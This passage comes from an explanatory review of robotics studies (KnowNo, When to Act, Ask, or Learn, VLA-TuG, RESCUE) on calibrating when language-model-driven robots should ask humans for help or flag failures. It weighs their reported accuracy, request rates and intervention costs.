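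In one experiment, a mobile robot at a kitchen counter could be told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one. Ren and colleagues aimed for a correct plan in 85 percent of cases. They compared their method with a simpler one that added options in order of probability until their total probability passed a threshold, which they tuned to give the same share of correct plans.

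| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Cases with a request for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Adding up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

Both methods that ask for help use the same softmax outputs, so the better threshold rule alone accounts for the drop of about a sixth in requests. This is good evidence that softmax outputs can be useful for deciding when to call a human if the uncertainty is about what the person wants.

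The robot still requested help often. The model's preferred plan was right in 62 percent of cases, so at most 38 percent needed help, but the robot requested it in 67 percent. Some of the extra requests were reasonable, since the model may have guessed correctly between two bowls by luck. When sorting toy food by a person's preferences, a task with several steps, the robot met its 75 percent target for correct plans but requested help in 92 percent of trials.

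A model with worse softmax outputs needed even more help. GPT-3.5 was biased toward options D and E regardless of their content. It still produced correct plans in 87 percent of cases, and the guarantee held, as it should mathematically. But to achieve this, it had to request help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for the original model.

Ren and colleagues also compared KnowNo with a method that gave the model 20 differently worded prompts and counted how often it chose each option. At moderate success levels, this method often succeeded with little human help. But it took 20 times as long, and in some cases none of the 20 runs chose the correct option, so no threshold on the counts could include it. The two methods also used different threshold rules, so the experiment doesn't show which signal ranks cases better.

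The KnowNo guarantee covers only the choice of plan. It assumes that the text describes the scene correctly, that the human answers correctly and that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. In the kitchen, 87 percent of plans were correct but only 76 percent of tasks succeeded. The softmax output over plans can't show that a gripper is about to drop a bowl. Taking over the controls also requires much more effort from the human than answering a question, so a rate that is acceptable for questions could be too high for handovers.

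### Acting, asking or requesting control

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* tries to remove the assumption that the robot can carry out its plan. A diffusion policy proposes ten action sequences, and a world model, a network that predicts future camera images, shows what each would lead to. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words. It then estimates which one matches the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option, and conformal prediction turns the estimates into a set. The robot does one of three things:

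- If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out.
- If the set contains several options, the robot asks a question, such as whether the person wants the left or the right bin.
- If the set contains only "none of the above", a person takes over by remote control, and the robot later learns from the correction.

To keep the model from being overconfident, the software first prompts it to list what the person might have meant and how likely each meaning is. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", but all ten proposed actions use the right-hand hole. If the model gives a 60 percent chance that the person is right-handed, "none of the above" should get close to 40 percent. Without this step, the model strongly favored the right-hand hole because it was the only option.

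In 20 trials with ambiguous instructions for placing a cup in a bin, a version without calibration carried out a wrong action in 8, compared with 2 for the calibrated version. Handovers were also less frequent than with two rules that did not use the model. The table shows the average share of each run during which the human gave input, counting each question as one step.

| Task | Calibrated model | Human decides when to step in | EnsembleDAgger |
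| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block in a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut on a peg (simulated) | 6% | 20% | 27% |

EnsembleDAgger can request help when its networks propose different movements, even if a person would accept any of them, so a method that considers outcomes would be expected to make fewer requests. The counting rule also favors that method, because reading and answering a question takes longer than one step of control.

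After learning from the corrections, the robot succeeded in 85 percent of the cup trials, which matches the target. With 40 trials, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 94 percent. The robot succeeded less often in the other tasks, at about 73 percent for the block and 68 percent for the nut. These lower rates do not necessarily mean the guarantee failed, because it covers the choice among acting, asking and requesting control, and it assumes the predicted outcomes are accurate. The paper attributes the shortfall to the difficulty of predicting precise contact.

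These results don't directly support a recalibrated softmax score, because in the main experiments the model wrote its probabilities out as text. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* also tested a softmax over the logits of the answer letters, and the results were worse. The softmax outputs often favored certain letters, as they had with GPT-3.5 in KnowNo. On the real cup task, only the version that listed possible meanings still worked well. In simulation, no version based on logits reached the target without asking too many questions. Conformal prediction can't correct a bias toward certain letters, because the bias is an error in how the answers are ranked.

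Neither study tests out-of-distribution states. The test cases for *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* came from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and for the cup task even the instructions came from the same list. This is the right way to check the mathematics, but it doesn't show how the robot would respond to a new kind of cup.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar tasks

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests thresholds on tasks that were absent from both training and calibration. Its detector, VLA-TuG, is a small network that takes a VLA model's internal features as input. It is trained on the part of each failed run before the mistake becomes apparent, so that it responds to warning signs rather than failures that have already happened.

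They set the threshold with Learn-then-Test, which limits false alarms and requires a minimum share of failures to be detected by the time the mistake becomes apparent. The software tries many thresholds on the calibration runs and keeps those for which the data support both limits with 90 percent confidence. If none qualifies, it returns no threshold, so the engineer knows the detector isn't good enough for the chosen targets.

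Podolinsky and colleagues compared this with two conformal methods that limit only false alarms, one with a constant threshold and one with a threshold that varies over time. The table gives results for a false-alarm target of 20 percent in 14 experiments, which differ in their random seed or in how they divide tasks into familiar and unfamiliar.

| | Learn-then-Test | Conformal, constant | Conformal, time-varying |
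| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments with a threshold | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| False alarms, familiar tasks | 10.4% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| False alarms, unfamiliar tasks | 15.5% | 37.2% | 30.7% |
| Target met on unfamiliar tasks | 5 of 7 | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Failures detected early, unfamiliar tasks | 37.0% | 61.8% | 47.0% |

The constant threshold came close to its target false-alarm rate on familiar tasks, but the rate almost doubled on unfamiliar ones. Learn-then-Test met its target more often, mainly because it was stricter. Its false-alarm rate on familiar tasks was about half the target, which left room for an increase on unfamiliar ones. However, it detected far fewer failures early.

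According to the abstract, VLA-TuG's bounds on both kinds of error remained valid on unseen tasks in up to 86 percent of runs, compared with at most 21 percent for baselines. The 86 percent applies only to false alarms, at a target of 15 percent. That bound held in 6 of the 7 experiments in which Learn-then-Test did not abstain, out of 14 in total. The required early-detection rate was also only 15 percent, and it held in 5 of those 7. The 21 percent is the highest figure for the constant threshold at targets of 15 percent or more, but the time-varying threshold held in 4 of 14 experiments, or 29 percent, at the 15 percent target.

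Limiting both error rates makes it possible to calculate what an alarm means. If a fraction π of runs fail, at least a share β of failures trigger an alarm, and at most a share α of successes do, then the chance that an alarm is genuine is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

With β = 0.35 and α = 0.20, Podolinsky and colleagues get a lower bound of 71 percent on the share of alarms that are genuine. But more than half of the runs in this benchmark failed. For a policy that fails in 1 percent of runs, the same two limits guarantee only that at least 1.7 percent of alarms are genuine. An engineer would need to re-estimate the failure rate after every move to a new workplace, even if both error rates stayed within their limits.

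### When an alarm pays for itself

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after an alarm. They ran two VLA models in simulation for 1,562 episodes and repeatedly saved the full state of the robot and its surroundings. They then restored these states and ran 128,340 alternative branches from them. In some branches, the policy continued with small random changes to its actions. In others, the robot first followed a fixed recovery script, in which it paused, sometimes lowered and opened its gripper, and backed away.

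This design shows what would have happened without the intervention, which nobody can normally see. Of 66 failures by one model, OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 contained any saved state from which continuing had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. With the script as a second option, the number rose to 34. But in one test with a deliberately weakened policy, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on what the robot or human does next.

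The paper also calculated whether stopping the robot at an alarm, resetting the scene and trying again lowers the total cost. A reset costs 1 unit, and a typical successful run costs 0.1. One detector, which raises an alarm when the gripper has stopped making progress, detected 88 percent of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Stopping there saves 87 steps, or about 0.09 units. A needless stop costs about 1.24 units for the reset and the replacement attempt, so one false alarm cancels the savings from about 14 correct ones. With 14 percent of runs failing, the detector lowers the total cost only if its false-alarm rate is below 1.01 percent, and the actual rate was 7.25 percent.

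Under these costs, even a detector that identified every failure at the first step would break even only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.0 to 3.3 percent. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested 15 combinations of detector and condition. Common measures of detection and timing favored the detectors in 61 of 75 judgments, but on cost, none of the 15 combinations was reliably better than never intervening. A rule that stopped every run still going at step 168 came closer to breaking even than the progress detector did.

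One detector measured the variation among eight sampled actions, which is similar to dropout spread. Its false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent was the lowest reported for the two unweakened policies, but using it still cost slightly more than never intervening. Thresholds also transferred poorly. A detector modeled on *SAFE* had a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent but reached 26.5 percent on held-out tasks. It did reduce costs in three of six tests with weakened policies, which failed more often.

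These results are a strong warning against judging a detector by its AUROC, but they don't show that calling a human is a bad idea. Every failure in the study was a run that reached the time limit, so the only loss was time. If a detected failure saves an amount S and a needless call costs K, the highest affordable false-alarm rate is

f = p/(1 − p) · d · S/K

where p is the share of runs that fail and d is the share of failures detected. For the progress detector, S/K was about 0.07. If a call prevented a loss as large as the cost of a needless call, S/K would be 1 and the limit would rise to about 14 percent, well above the actual 7.25 percent. If failures broke equipment or injured someone, almost any false-alarm rate would pay, provided that the operator kept responding.

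The alarms would also have to come early enough for the human to prevent the failure. When OpenVLA-OFT's failures were recoverable by continuing, the last recoverable state was typically at step 44, about 90 steps before the progress detector's average alarm. A skilled operator could probably rescue some later states that neither the policy nor the script could, but *RESCUE* did not test human operators.
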